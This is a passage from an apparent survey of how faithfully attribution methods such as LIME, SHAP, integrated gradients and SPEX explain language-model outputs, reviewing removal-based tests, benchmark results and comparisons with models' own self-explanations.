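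### Repairs and their costs

One way to avoid broken text is to fill each gap with plausible words and average the model's predictions over many fillings. Hase and colleagues compared this with four other ways of removing words from the input to BERT and its relative RoBERTa. They removed the same random words with each method and measured the classifiers' accuracy, reasoning that any difference must come from how strange the resulting input was to the model. Accuracy was highest with mask tokens and with a setting that stops the network from attending to the removed words. With plausible fillings, it was often more than 10 points lower than with the best method, and the fillings took so much computation that the researchers left them out of their training experiments.

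This is surprising for a method meant to produce natural text. One possible reason is that the inserted words are themselves evidence for the classifier. A language model that fills the gap in "a … film" may insert "great", which reads naturally but misleads the classifier. If so, low accuracy does not prove that the text was out of distribution. The good result for mask tokens may also be particular to models like BERT, which, unlike most LLMs, learned to fill in such tokens during pretraining.

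Another remedy is to train a new model on incomplete inputs. Hooker and colleagues proposed this for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and called it ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The researcher removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on what remains and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy suggests that the attribution method found pixels with more of the useful information. According to Lyu and colleagues, retrained networks still had decent accuracy with 90% of the pixels gone, so much of the drop seen in tests without retraining may have come from unfamiliar images.

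ROAR requires too much retraining to be feasible for an LLM. Hooker and colleagues repeat the training five times for every method and every level of removal, so comparing six methods at five levels would take 150 networks. The results also describe the retrained networks, which may rely on different cues from the original network that the user wanted to explain. If several features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed, in which case correctly highlighting one of them does not improve a method's score.

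Retraining also introduces new clues and biases. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry explanations. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's scores brought its ROAR result level with those of two methods that produce smoother maps, which fits that finding.

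Hase and colleagues prefer to train the model on incomplete texts before anyone uses or explains it. Their method, counterfactual training, adds a copy of each training text with the same label but at least half the tokens removed at random. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The best comprehensiveness score that random search could find fell by as much as 24 points, which suggests that some high scores on classifiers trained without these copies came from erratic responses to incomplete texts.

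Feng and colleagues trained a network to be as uncertain as possible about reduced inputs. Accuracy on complete questions stayed about the same, and the average reduced question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. Their method is nearly the opposite of counterfactual training, which teaches a model to give the original label even when most of the text is missing. Both methods teach the model how to respond to fragments, but someone has to choose that response, and the explanations will reflect the choice. Applying either method to a finished model also changes the model that the user wanted to explain.

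Comparing the top-ranked words with randomly chosen ones takes much less computation and doesn't change the model. If removing the top words lowers the probability much more than removing the same number of random words, damage to the text probably doesn't explain the whole drop. On the film reviews in *ERASER*, LIME's score of 0.187 is 0.129 higher than the score for random words. Subtracting the random score corrects for the damage only approximately, because deleting a verb may damage a sentence more than deleting "the". It also doesn't remove the circularity, since both scores come from deleting words.

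### Predicting interventions that the model was trained on

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the out-of-distribution objection into the definition of faithfulness. They call an attribution faithful, for a given model and a given set of interventions, if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effects of the interventions to within a stated tolerance.
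- Validity: the model's training included such interventions, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

If Δ is the observed change in the output, Δ̂ the change that the scores predict and ξ the tolerance, agreement requires

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

The definition is useful because it forces a researcher to name the interventions. Even on two words, a method's scores can be faithful for some interventions and not for others. In the "not good" example, integrated gradients gave −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good". These scores predict that hiding "not" will raise the probability of "positive" by 0.45, but it rises by 0.80. They predict that hiding "good" will lower it by 0.05, but it rises by 0.30. Both errors are 0.35. The scores correctly predict a rise of 0.40 when both words are hidden. The leave-one-out scores of −0.80 and −0.30 are right about each single word but predict a rise of 1.10 for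 the pair, an error of 0.70.

Madsen and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods usually violate one of the conditions. Perturbation methods such as SHAP lack validity when they compare real words with a replacement that the model never learned to treat as missing information. Gradients may lack agreement because they measure only tiny changes.

Madsen and colleagues therefore trained a model to meet the conditions. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, which learns by reconstructing randomly masked tokens. Training masks anywhere from a few tokens to nearly all of them, so text with gaps resembles what the model was trained on. Its output also passes through a layer of concepts, many with human-readable labels. The concepts' contributions are added together with an explicit remainder, so removing one concept's term changes the output score by exactly the amount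 that the attribution gives. They report that the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation.

Madsen and colleagues make a weaker case for their input scores than for their concept scores. They define a token's score as the change in output when a mask token replaces it, which is a leave-one-out score, but they compute integrated gradients. On "not good", the two methods give opposite signs for "good". Training includes the mask token, where the integrated-gradients path starts, but it replaces only whole tokens and so never includes the blends of mask and word along the path. The four interpretability measures that the researchers track as their models grow all concern concepts, so they do not test whether the input scores agree with the effects of masking.

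Jacovi and Goldberg warned in 2020 that calling a method "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Attention once had a reputation for being inherently interpretable, so a model designed to be interpretable should face the same tests as any other model.

Post-hoc methods also remain the only option for most models already in use, since an explanation of Steerling-8B does not explain another model's answer. Madsen and colleagues accept that such methods can succeed in principle but object that ordinary training does not guarantee it. Even without a guarantee, a user can measure how well an explanation predicts the model's output when new parts of the input are removed.

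Validity is harder to establish for an ordinary LLM. It is less of a concern when the user deletes whole sentences or documents, because the rest of the prompt is usually normal text. It hardly matters when they actually intend to make the deletion, for example to remove a suspected injection.

Madsen and colleagues also object that two equally accurate models can produce contradictory attributions for the same input, so an explanation may depend on which of them training happened to produce. This is a good reason not to treat one model's scores as facts about heart disease or hiring, but it doesn't undermine them as a description of the model a hospital or employer is using.

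## What faithfulness tests on language models have found

Only experiments can show how well an attribution describes the model in use, and most of the experiments in the previous section used classifiers such as BERT. Tests on models that write text are newer, and few of them include LIME or SHAP. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) tested attention and gradient methods. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) tested LIME and Kernel SHAP on a small Llama model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used larger Llama models, but compared its method with a plain linear fit that resembles LIME without the proximity weights.

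| Study | Text-writing models | Tasks | LIME or SHAP tested on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and Chakraborty | Seven, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Sentiment, inference, news topics | No |
| Huang and Chan | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B | Sentiment, yes/no questions, open-ended text | No |
| Kang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Questions about a supplied text | Both |
| Butler and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B | Questions about a supplied text | No, only the similar linear fit |

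The results range from explanations that do better than randomly chosen words 97% of the time to explanations that usually do worse. Much of the difference comes from the task and how the researchers removed words.

### A comparison with random words

Basu and Chakraborty test whether the words that an explanation ranks highest preserve the model's prediction better than the same number of random words. Their example is the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model calls positive with a probability of 0.78. Attention ranks "gorgeous" and "seductive" highest. With only these two words left, the probability is 0.72, and with an empty text it is 0.50. The share of the prediction that survives is

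(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

They then do the same calculation for 50 random pairs of words. If attention's pair beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. A random explanation should have a win rate of about 50%.

The formula counts a tie as a loss, which lowers the chance level for very short texts. If a five-word text has one top word, a random draw picks the same word a fifth of the time, so a random explanation would win 40% of its comparisons.

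The researchers also ran the test with a second removal operator, which replaced the other words instead of deleting them. The replacements were stretches of text from other examples in the dataset, after filtering out words that give away the label. In the film example, the win rate falls from 92% to 44%, because "gorgeous" and "seductive" have to outweigh new words such as "slow" and "familiar".

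### When the operator changes the verdict

The seven models were GPT-2, LFM2, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek. Basu and Chakraborty used 500 texts from each of four English datasets and kept the top 20% of tokens. SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, IMDb contains whole reviews, and AG News contains news items to sort by topic. In e-SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Some of the win rates were as follows:

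| Model and method | Dataset | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, attention | e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, gradient | e-SNLI | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gradient | e-SNLI | 97.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, attention | e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, attention | IMDb | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, attention | IMDb | 94.9% | 96.3% |
| LFM2 2.6B, attention | SST-2 | 45.4% | 45.5% |

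The first row has the same model and explanations in both columns, but the result drops from very good to slightly worse than chance. The answer to an e-SNLI question depends on how two sentences relate, and replacement text introduces new relations that may compete with the original one. This cannot fully explain the drop, because the gradient's top words did equally well under both operators on the same model and dataset. Attention's top words seem to have been enough to produce the prediction by themselves, but not enough to preserve it alongside other text.

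A gap of 44 points is also unusual. Across the 21 attention results on the three short-text datasets, deletion gave the higher win rate in 14, but the median gap was only 1.7 points and the second-largest was 11.2. On the long IMDb reviews, replacement gave the higher rate for four of the seven models, by more than 20 points for both Llama models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves badly damaged text, while replacement keeps the review at its natural length.

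They recommend reporting both operators and putting more trust in results on which the two agree. This is sensible, and for Qwen on IMDb both operators give strong evidence that attention found words that matter. But agreement alone does not show faithfulness, because the two also agree that attention did no better than random words for LFM2 on SST-2.

### Explanations worse than random words

With deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, dataset and method had a win rate below 50%. Of these, 14 used gradients and four used attention. In four sentences that the researchers examined, the gradient on Llama 3.1 ranked a word such as "a" or "uses" highest and ignored adjectives like "gorgeous". Its win rate on those sentences was 0% under both operators. A raw sufficiency score would not have shown that these explanations were worse than random picks.

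Basu and Chakraborty describe all 18 combinations as "anti-faithful", which is too strong for many of them. Nine are within five points of 50%, roughly the margin of error they report for results of this kind, so these may be at chance. Only two are below 40%: the gradient on GPT-2 for e-SNLI (29.5%) and on DeepSeek for AG News (39.1%).

Even the GPT-2 result depends on how the researchers phrased the prompt. With three different wordings of the e-SNLI task, the gradient's win rate was 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6%. The result also depends on the share of tokens kept. On German reviews with GPT-2, the gradient did better than attention when the researchers kept the top 10% of tokens (54.5% against 47.2%), but much worse when they kept half (42.0% against 66.6%). On French reviews with GPT-2, attention's win rate was only 15.8%, but no French result fell below 47% in a separate test that varied the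 share of tokens kept, so the low figure may not be reliable.

The study tested LIME only on BERT, where it did well on short texts and badly on long ones. On SST-2, LIME's top words preserved 0.617 of the prediction, the most of four methods, with integrated gradients second at 0.492. On IMDb, LIME scored only 0.182, against 0.519 for the gradient method. On two datasets of questions about longer passages, LIME came last, although no method exceeded 0.11. This pattern is not surprising, because LIME has many more words to separate in a long review. The study does not show whether the pattern would hold for a model that writes text.

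### No link with human rationales

The e-SNLI dataset also records which words people marked as the reason for each answer. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, Basu and Chakraborty tested whether explanations that overlapped more with these marks had higher win rates. The six correlations, each computed from 351 to 493 examples, were between −0.018 and 0.033, so explanations closer to the human marks were not more faithful.

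This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging faithfulness by human opinion, but it covers only one dataset and includes a model that may not have been able to do the task. In the test of prompt wordings, GPT-2 answered 31% to 34% of e-SNLI questions correctly, about the same as the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. A model that is guessing may not rely on the words that people consider decisive. The correlation might be higher for a model that solves the task, especially one that solves it as people do.

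### Scores that rose with the number of words kept

Huang and Chan found a different problem in a test that Zhao and Shan had proposed to avoid sharp deletions. This soft test keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and sets the other embeddings to zero. It then measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

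If d is the distance between the model's output on the full input and on the perturbed one, and d₀ is the distance between its output on the full input and on an entirely blank one, then

soft sufficiency = (d₀ − d) / d₀, with negative values set to zero

For soft comprehensiveness, the software keeps each token with probability 1 minus its score, and the result is d / d₀. A good explanation is meant to score high on both measures.

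A method can do better on both tests just by giving every token a higher score, because the sufficiency test then keeps more words and the comprehensiveness test removes more. On IMDb reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a soft sufficiency of 0.132. Attention kept 17 words and got 0.052, and DeepLIFT, a method that passes the output signal back through the network, kept 20 and got 0.087. Random scores beat every method in the comparison except Huang and Chan's own, Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words and got 0.138.

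Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, π. It raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the m new scores average π:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = π

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 average 0.42. If the target is 0.60, α is 0.5, and the new scores are the square roots 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30. The ranking of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

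### How the methods ranked after the correction

The comparison used two sentiment datasets, BoolQ (a dataset of yes/no questions), and two sets of open-ended writing tasks. Besides methods already described, it included value zeroing, which blanks out a token's content inside the network, and ReAGent, which replaces words with suggestions from another language model. Grad-ELLM combines gradients with a smoothed form of attention. The averages over the five datasets are below. Higher is better for every score.

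| Method | Llama, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | Mistral, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
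| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

Every method beats random scores on sufficiency for both models, and all the methods except ReAGent score close together. On comprehensiveness, random scores beat attention, value zeroing and ReAGent on Llama. On Mistral, random scores beat the plain gradient and gradient times input, but the best and worst results differ by only 0.030.

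The Llama averages for comprehensiveness depend heavily on BoolQ, where scores range from 1.56 to 2.40, compared with 0.29 to 0.81 on the other four datasets. Without BoolQ, value zeroing and attention have the highest averages, at 0.568 and 0.567. Grad-ELLM falls to 0.550, and random scores average 0.502, ahead of only ReAGent. The study's design also favored Grad-ELLM, because the researchers chose the number of layers it uses for each dataset and model based on which number did best on these measures.

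On ordinary deletion and insertion tests with Llama, every method beat random scores on average, though ReAGent only barely. Value zeroing had the best average among the existing methods on the deletion test, although it scored poorly overall on soft comprehensiveness. The existing methods therefore find words that affect these models' outputs, but the evidence doesn't show which method is the most faithful.

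### LIME and Kernel SHAP on a model that writes answers

Kang and colleagues tested LIME and Kernel SHAP on Llama 3.2 3B, using 100 questions from Hotpot QA and 100 from DROP, whose questions require steps such as counting or adding up numbers from a paragraph. The methods scored sentences for Hotpot QA and words for DROP, estimating how much each part affected the average log probability of the tokens in the original answer. To remove a part, the software replaced it with a marker for an unknown word.

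After each method produced its scores, the researchers made 10,000 new copies of the prompt with random parts masked and calculated R², the share of the variation in the target score that the explanation predicted. A negative R² means the explanation predicted worse than giving the average every time. SPEX, the researchers' own method, also scores combinations of parts.

| Dataset | Parts in the text | LIME | Kernel SHAP | SPEX |
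|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotpot QA (sentences) | 8–15 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.87 |
| | 16–31 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| | 32–63 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| | 64–127 | 0.53 | −0.31 | 0.63 |
| DROP (words) | 32–63 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| | 64–127 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| | 128–255 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| | 256–511 | 0.43 | −5.29 | 0.48 |
| | 512–1,023 | 0.46 | −0.23 | 0.55 |

LIME predicted between 29% and 53% of the variation, even though its formula was fitted to between 16,000 and 43,000 queries per prompt, several times the usual number. Its proximity weights made little difference in eight of the nine groups, where a linear fit with equal weights scored within 0.02 of LIME. In the ninth, the equal-weight fit scored 0.10 higher.

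Kernel SHAP can score poorly on this test even when it calculates Shapley values correctly, because its fit has to match the model's output on the full and empty prompts exactly, while the test copies were missing about half their parts. In the "not good" example, this requirement changes only the intercept, but it lowers R² from 0.63 for the equal-weight fit to 0.25. Shapley values are therefore a poor choice for predicting what the model will do with half the prompt missing.

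### What interactions add

SPEX describes the model's output with a sum of terms, one for each group of parts that matters. Every term has a fixed size, called a Fourier coefficient, and its sign depends on which parts are present. If F(T) is the coefficient for the group T, the predicted output for a copy that keeps the parts in S is

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T), summed over all groups T

where |S ∩ T| is the number of parts in T that the copy keeps. For "not good", the coefficients are 0.475 for the empty group, 0.225 for "not", −0.025 for "good" and −0.175 for the pair. With both words present, the sum is 0.475 − 0.225 + 0.025 − 0.175 = 0.10, the classifier's actual probability.

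Multiplying the coefficients for single words by −2 gives −0.45 and +0.05, the scores from the equal-weight linear fit. The squared coefficients, excluding the one for the empty group, show how much of the variation each term accounts for. The single words account for 63%, and the pair accounts for the other 37%, which is the share the linear fit missed.

A text with 100 sentences has about 79 million groups of up to five sentences, too many to test one by one. Kang and colleagues developed SPEX on the assumption that only a few groups matter. It chooses which sentences to mask in each copy of the text using an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver repair a message damaged in transmission. Each important group changes the model's output in a distinctive pattern across the copies, and SPEX decodes that pattern to identify the group. For texts of 64 to 127 sentences, SPEX needed about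 30,000 queries and found 73 terms on average. The method can fail if many groups matter at once.

SPEX's gain over LIME was largest on short texts. On Hotpot QA it fell from 0.49 on texts of 8 to 15 sentences to 0.10 on texts of 64 to 127, and on DROP it fell from 0.29 for the shortest group to 0.09 for the longest. SPEX's R² also fell on Hotpot QA, so it may have missed many interactions in the longer texts, and the smaller gain doesn't show that interactions matter less there. A fit that included every group of up to three sentences did better than SPEX on texts of 16 to 31 sentences (0.72 against 0.67), but the researchers could not run it on longer ones.

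Butler and colleagues reduced the number of queries about tenfold with a method called ProxySPEX. They observed that large groups usually matter only if smaller groups within them matter too. ProxySPEX therefore uses decision trees, which tend to find such nested patterns, to imitate the model's output, and then extracts the important groups from the trees. On texts of 64 to 128 sentences from Hotpot QA and 256 to 512 words from DROP, it predicted the outputs of the two Llama models better than the linear fit did. Across all four datasets, the average improvement was 15% to 25%. The evidence for nested patterns is weaker for models that generate text, since the researchers measured the nesting on a DistilBERT classifier and a model that matches images with captions.

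SPEX mostly failed to beat the linear fit in these tests because it had too few queries, so a more detailed explanation is not automatically more accurate. It is also harder to read. Few users could make sense of 200 scores for pairs and triples added to an already long list of 100 sentence scores.

Kang and colleagues also cite the overlap between the groups SPEX found and the sentences annotators had marked as necessary for answering Hotpot QA questions. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators marked a flat list, which does not show how the marked parts combine. In any case, such overlap is evidence of plausibility. The predictions on new masked copies are better evidence that the interactions are real.

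A reader can check an explanation more directly by removing the text it flags, as one SPEX case study shows. Llama 3.2 3B was given a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which says that pulling the lever might strain the reader's muscles. Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, although the sentence should have made the right answer easier. The scores identified a real influence, but the model still failed on most attempts, so the sentence was only a small part of the problem.

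### More queries and repeated runs

An explanation can predict badly because it used too few queries or because its formula is too simple, and more computation helps only with the first problem. Butler and colleagues tried four query budgets, ranging from about 1,300 to 5,300 queries for a text of 100 sentences. ProxySPEX kept improving as the budget grew, while the linear fit levelled off. Most of the linear fit's remaining error then comes from interactions, so doubling the number of queries will mainly give a more precise estimate of the same imperfect formula.

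A formula that misses half the variation can still give almost the same scores in every run. Suppose that 50 sentences matter equally and that a linear fit with equal weights explains 40% of the variation, similar to LIME's results on Hotpot QA. If we measure everything in standard deviations of the target score, each sentence has a score of about 0.18 in size. With N queries, the standard error of each score is roughly

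2 · √0.6 / √N

This is 0.02 for 5,000 queries, about an eighth of the score, so repeated runs would agree well. For 500 queries it is 0.07, and the ranking of the sentences would change noticeably between runs. If only two or three sentences matter, their scores are larger and fewer queries are enough.

This calculation assumes that the same prompt always gives the same target score. Kang and colleagues did not report how much LIME's or SHAP's scores varied between repeated runs on Llama. Only Kancharla made such an observation, on the much smaller DistilBERT.

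### Why the results differ

On Hotpot QA, ContextCite predicted the effects of removing sentences well with only 32 queries, while LIME explained about half the variation or less with thousands of queries. These findings are compatible because the linear datamodeling score used for ContextCite measures only how well the predictions are ordered, while the R² used for LIME also measures how accurate their sizes are. The studies also used different Llama models, target scores and removal operators.

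The method of removing text may matter most. ContextCite deletes whole sentences and leaves ordinary text, while SPEX replaces what it removes with markers for unknown words. Basu and Chakraborty tried such markers on GPT-2, and attention's win rate on 100 SST-2 sentences fell from 59.8% with deletion to 12.9%. They concluded that the markers make generative models produce degenerate output. If the model gives the same output for every masked text, all comparisons are ties, which count as losses. Llama 3.2 may handle the markers better than GPT-2, but LIME's R² in the SPEX study still describes Llama's response to prompts full of markers, and it could be higher or lower if the same sentences were deleted.

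An explanation can score as faithful more easily on some tasks than on others. A long film review usually contains many words that reveal the writer's opinion, so an explanation can miss several and still preserve the prediction. That may be why Qwen and Mistral have high win rates on IMDb for both attention and gradients. A sentence in SST-2 may have only one or two such words, so an explanation that misses them has no others to include. Questions in Hotpot QA often need facts from two documents, which produces interactions that a linear formula cannot represent.

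Attribution scores seem to be more accurate for larger units of text, at least with linear methods. LIME's R² was 0.38 to 0.53 for sentences and 0.29 to 0.46 for words, and ContextCite was also less accurate for words. The sentence and word results in SPEX come from different datasets, so some of this difference may be due to the questions rather than the size of the units. Still, a user who wants to know which part of a prompt influenced an answer has better evidence for trusting sentence scores than word scores.

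### From small open models to the strongest ones

Nearly all of these results come from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The exceptions are a run by Huang and Chan on Llama 3.1 70B and ContextCite's smaller test on a Llama model of the same size. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, and most are closed, so outsiders cannot compute their attention weights or gradients.

Some findings carry over to other models because they concern the tests and formulas. At any model size, a soft test that rewards methods for keeping more words is unfair, and a list of single-word scores cannot represent an interaction between words. It is also reasonable to expect results on a new model to depend on the removal operator until someone shows otherwise.

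The ranking of methods is less likely to carry over. With BoolQ left out, value zeroing tied for first on soft comprehensiveness on Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 0.568 against 0.502 for random scores. On the 70B model it scored 0.352 against 0.347, so its advantage almost disappeared. Attention was at or near the top on both models. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Huang and Chan ran the larger one with its weights compressed to 4 bits, but the change is a good reason not to choose a method for a large model based on results from a small one.

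Greater capability could change the results in either direction. A stronger model may handle damaged text better, which would make scores depend less on the operator. It may also answer more questions without relying on the sentences in the prompt, which would then get scores near zero. Or it may combine more parts of the prompt, in which case a linear fit would miss more. Results from a model that performs at about chance on a task, as GPT-2 apparently did on e-SNLI, are especially poor evidence about a model that performs it well.

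Users of a closed model can still test an explanation by removing parts of their own prompts. With ten documents in a prompt, they can remove each of the 45 possible pairs in turn and check whether removing the two highest-scoring documents changes the answer more than removing any other pair.

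## Attributions compared with models' own explanations, and their use by people

Testing pairs of documents takes many queries, while asking the model why it answered as it did takes only one more response. An LLM will usually give a fluent reason, called a self-explanation. Self-explanations and attribution scores often disagree, and comparing them does not show which is right. Whether either one helps people make better decisions is a separate question.

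### Asking ChatGPT to score the words

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT classify film reviews and score every word from −1 to 1. It gave the scores before the classification in some runs and after it in others. For "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", ChatGPT gave "entertainment" and "education" 0.75 each, "Offers" and "rare" 0.50 each, and every other word 0.

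The researchers compared these lists with the results of LIME and occlusion (leave-one-out deletion). ChatGPT's own scores did about as well as both methods on tests such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but agreed poorly with both on which words mattered.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the target score was a confidence figure that ChatGPT wrote as text. For the review above, it wrote 1.000. If it still writes 1.000 after someone deletes a word, that word's deletion score is zero. If this happens for most words, LIME and occlusion have almost nothing to measure. Huang and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT's predictions were too coarse for the usual tests. They fault the tests more than the model, because people could not say precisely how one word in a long sentence affected them either.

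*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports similar doubts about three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The words the models picked out as reasons matched human judgement well but did not always describe the decision fully or accurately. Asking for a counterfactual worked better. The model rewrites the text so that its answer should change, and the user can check this with one query on the new text, though some rewrites fail.

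### CC-SHAP

A self-explanation in ordinary sentences contains no scores to compare with an attribution. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, solve this by computing attributions twice, in a measure called CC-SHAP:

1. The model answers a question, and the software estimates how much each token of the prompt contributed to the answer.
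2. The model explains its answer. The software estimates how much each prompt token contributed to every token of the explanation, and combines these into one score per prompt token.
3. The software measures how similar the two lists of scores are.

The table below applies this to the invented review "Wonderful acting, dull plot", with two possible explanations of the same answer.

| | Answer | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
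|---|---|---|---|
| Wonderful | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| acting | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| dull | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| plot | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Cosine similarity to the answer | | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Rank correlation with the answer | | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The first explanation depends on much the same words as the answer, while the second depends mainly on "acting", which hardly affected the answer. The Shapley values behind such scores are rough estimates. For a prompt of p tokens, CC-SHAP samples only 2p + 1 combinations of tokens. A 50-token prompt has about 10¹⁵ possible combinations, of which CC-SHAP samples 101.

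Parcalabescu and Frank call the result self-consistency rather than faithfulness. They make the same point about earlier tests, such as one that inserts a word into the prompt and counts the explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes but the explanation does not mention the word. Such tests compare a model's outputs with each other, and these could match even if the model computed its answers and explanations in quite different ways. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and the earlier tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, the results differed widely between tests.

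They do regard similar contributions as a necessary condition for a faithful explanation, but even this condition seems too strong. Suppose a model truthfully explains that an applicant's name made no difference to its decision. The name contributed nothing to the answer, but the explanation could hardly mention the name without depending on it, so CC-SHAP would give a true statement a lower score. The measure shows which words made the text of the explanation probable, which can differ from what the explanation claims about those words.

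### The same comparison with LIME

CC-SHAP takes so much computation that its first evaluation used only 100 test examples. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, replaced the Shapley values with LIME and, separately, with a version of integrated gradients. This let them cover more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations. Two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, answered four sets of multiple-choice questions and wrote five explanations for each answer.

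| Similarity between answer and explanation | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.46 |
| Average cosine similarity | 0.02 to 0.16 | about 0.02 |

By either method, the words that drove a model's answer were only loosely related to those that drove its explanation. Explanations of the same answer also varied a great deal in consistency. On one dataset, the least consistent of the 8-billion-parameter model's five explanations had an average rank correlation of 0.05, and the most consistent had 0.32.

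Some of this inconsistency could be noise in LIME, which used 500 perturbed copies per text. If two runs of LIME on the same answer had a rank correlation of only 0.5, even an explanation that depended on exactly the same words would score about 0.5. Conversely, because both lists come from the same method, they will look more alike than they should if that method tends to give certain tokens high scores whatever the output is. This may partly explain why integrated gradients gave higher correlations.

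Consistency did not help to identify wrong answers. The average rank correlations for right and wrong answers never differed by more than 0.011.

Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer the most consistent of the five explanations to the least consistent. Consistency improved, including on other datasets, and accuracy did not fall. But the gains did not carry over from one attribution method to the other, so a model that became more consistent according to LIME did not become more consistent according to integrated gradients. The researchers conclude that the two methods capture different notions of relevance. Any description of a model as "self-consistent" should therefore name the method used.

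### SHAP values and stated effects on financial data

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared SHAP values with the models' own statements about features. Four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters estimated the probability that a company would go bankrupt, that a borrower would repay a loan, or that a finance worker's licence would lapse. The researchers computed SHAP values for 250 cases per task. They classed a feature's impact as positive if the correlation between its values and its SHAP values was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral in between.

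They also asked each model whether the feature would have a positive, neutral or negative impact, with or without a brief rationale. Random guessing among three answers would agree with SHAP 33% of the time.

| Model | Agreement without a rationale | Agreement with a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

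Each figure averages three tasks with 47 features in total, so the differences are based on small counts. Across all four models, asking for a rationale raised the number of matches from 69 to 78 out of 188.

AlMarri and colleagues conclude that the models cannot identify how a feature affects their classifications, but their question does not quite test this. They named a feature and asked what impact it would have "on the classification task", without showing the model any case or any of its own predictions, so a model could reasonably have answered from what it knew about finance. They also suspect that words such as "profit" and "cash" in the feature names shaped the replies, and suggest replacing the names with neutral labels.

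The models were also poor classifiers, scoring between 0.43 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The study is therefore good evidence that users should not assume a small model's predictions follow what it says about a feature in general, but much weaker evidence about explanations of particular predictions.

### Which side is wrong?

Suppose a model classifies "not good" as negative and explains that "not" reverses the meaning of "good". The Shapley values from the earlier example are −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good". The explanation and the scores disagree about how much "good" mattered, but neither is wrong, because the explanation describes an interaction between the two words and the scores average over it.

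In other cases, the attribution and the model's own explanation disagree because one of them is wrong. The attribution may come from too few queries or from the model's odd responses to masked text, and the explanation may be plausible but unrelated to how the model reached its answer. All of these cases can produce the same low agreement score, so finding out which has happened requires changing the input and seeing what the model does.

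### Checking explanations against measured effects

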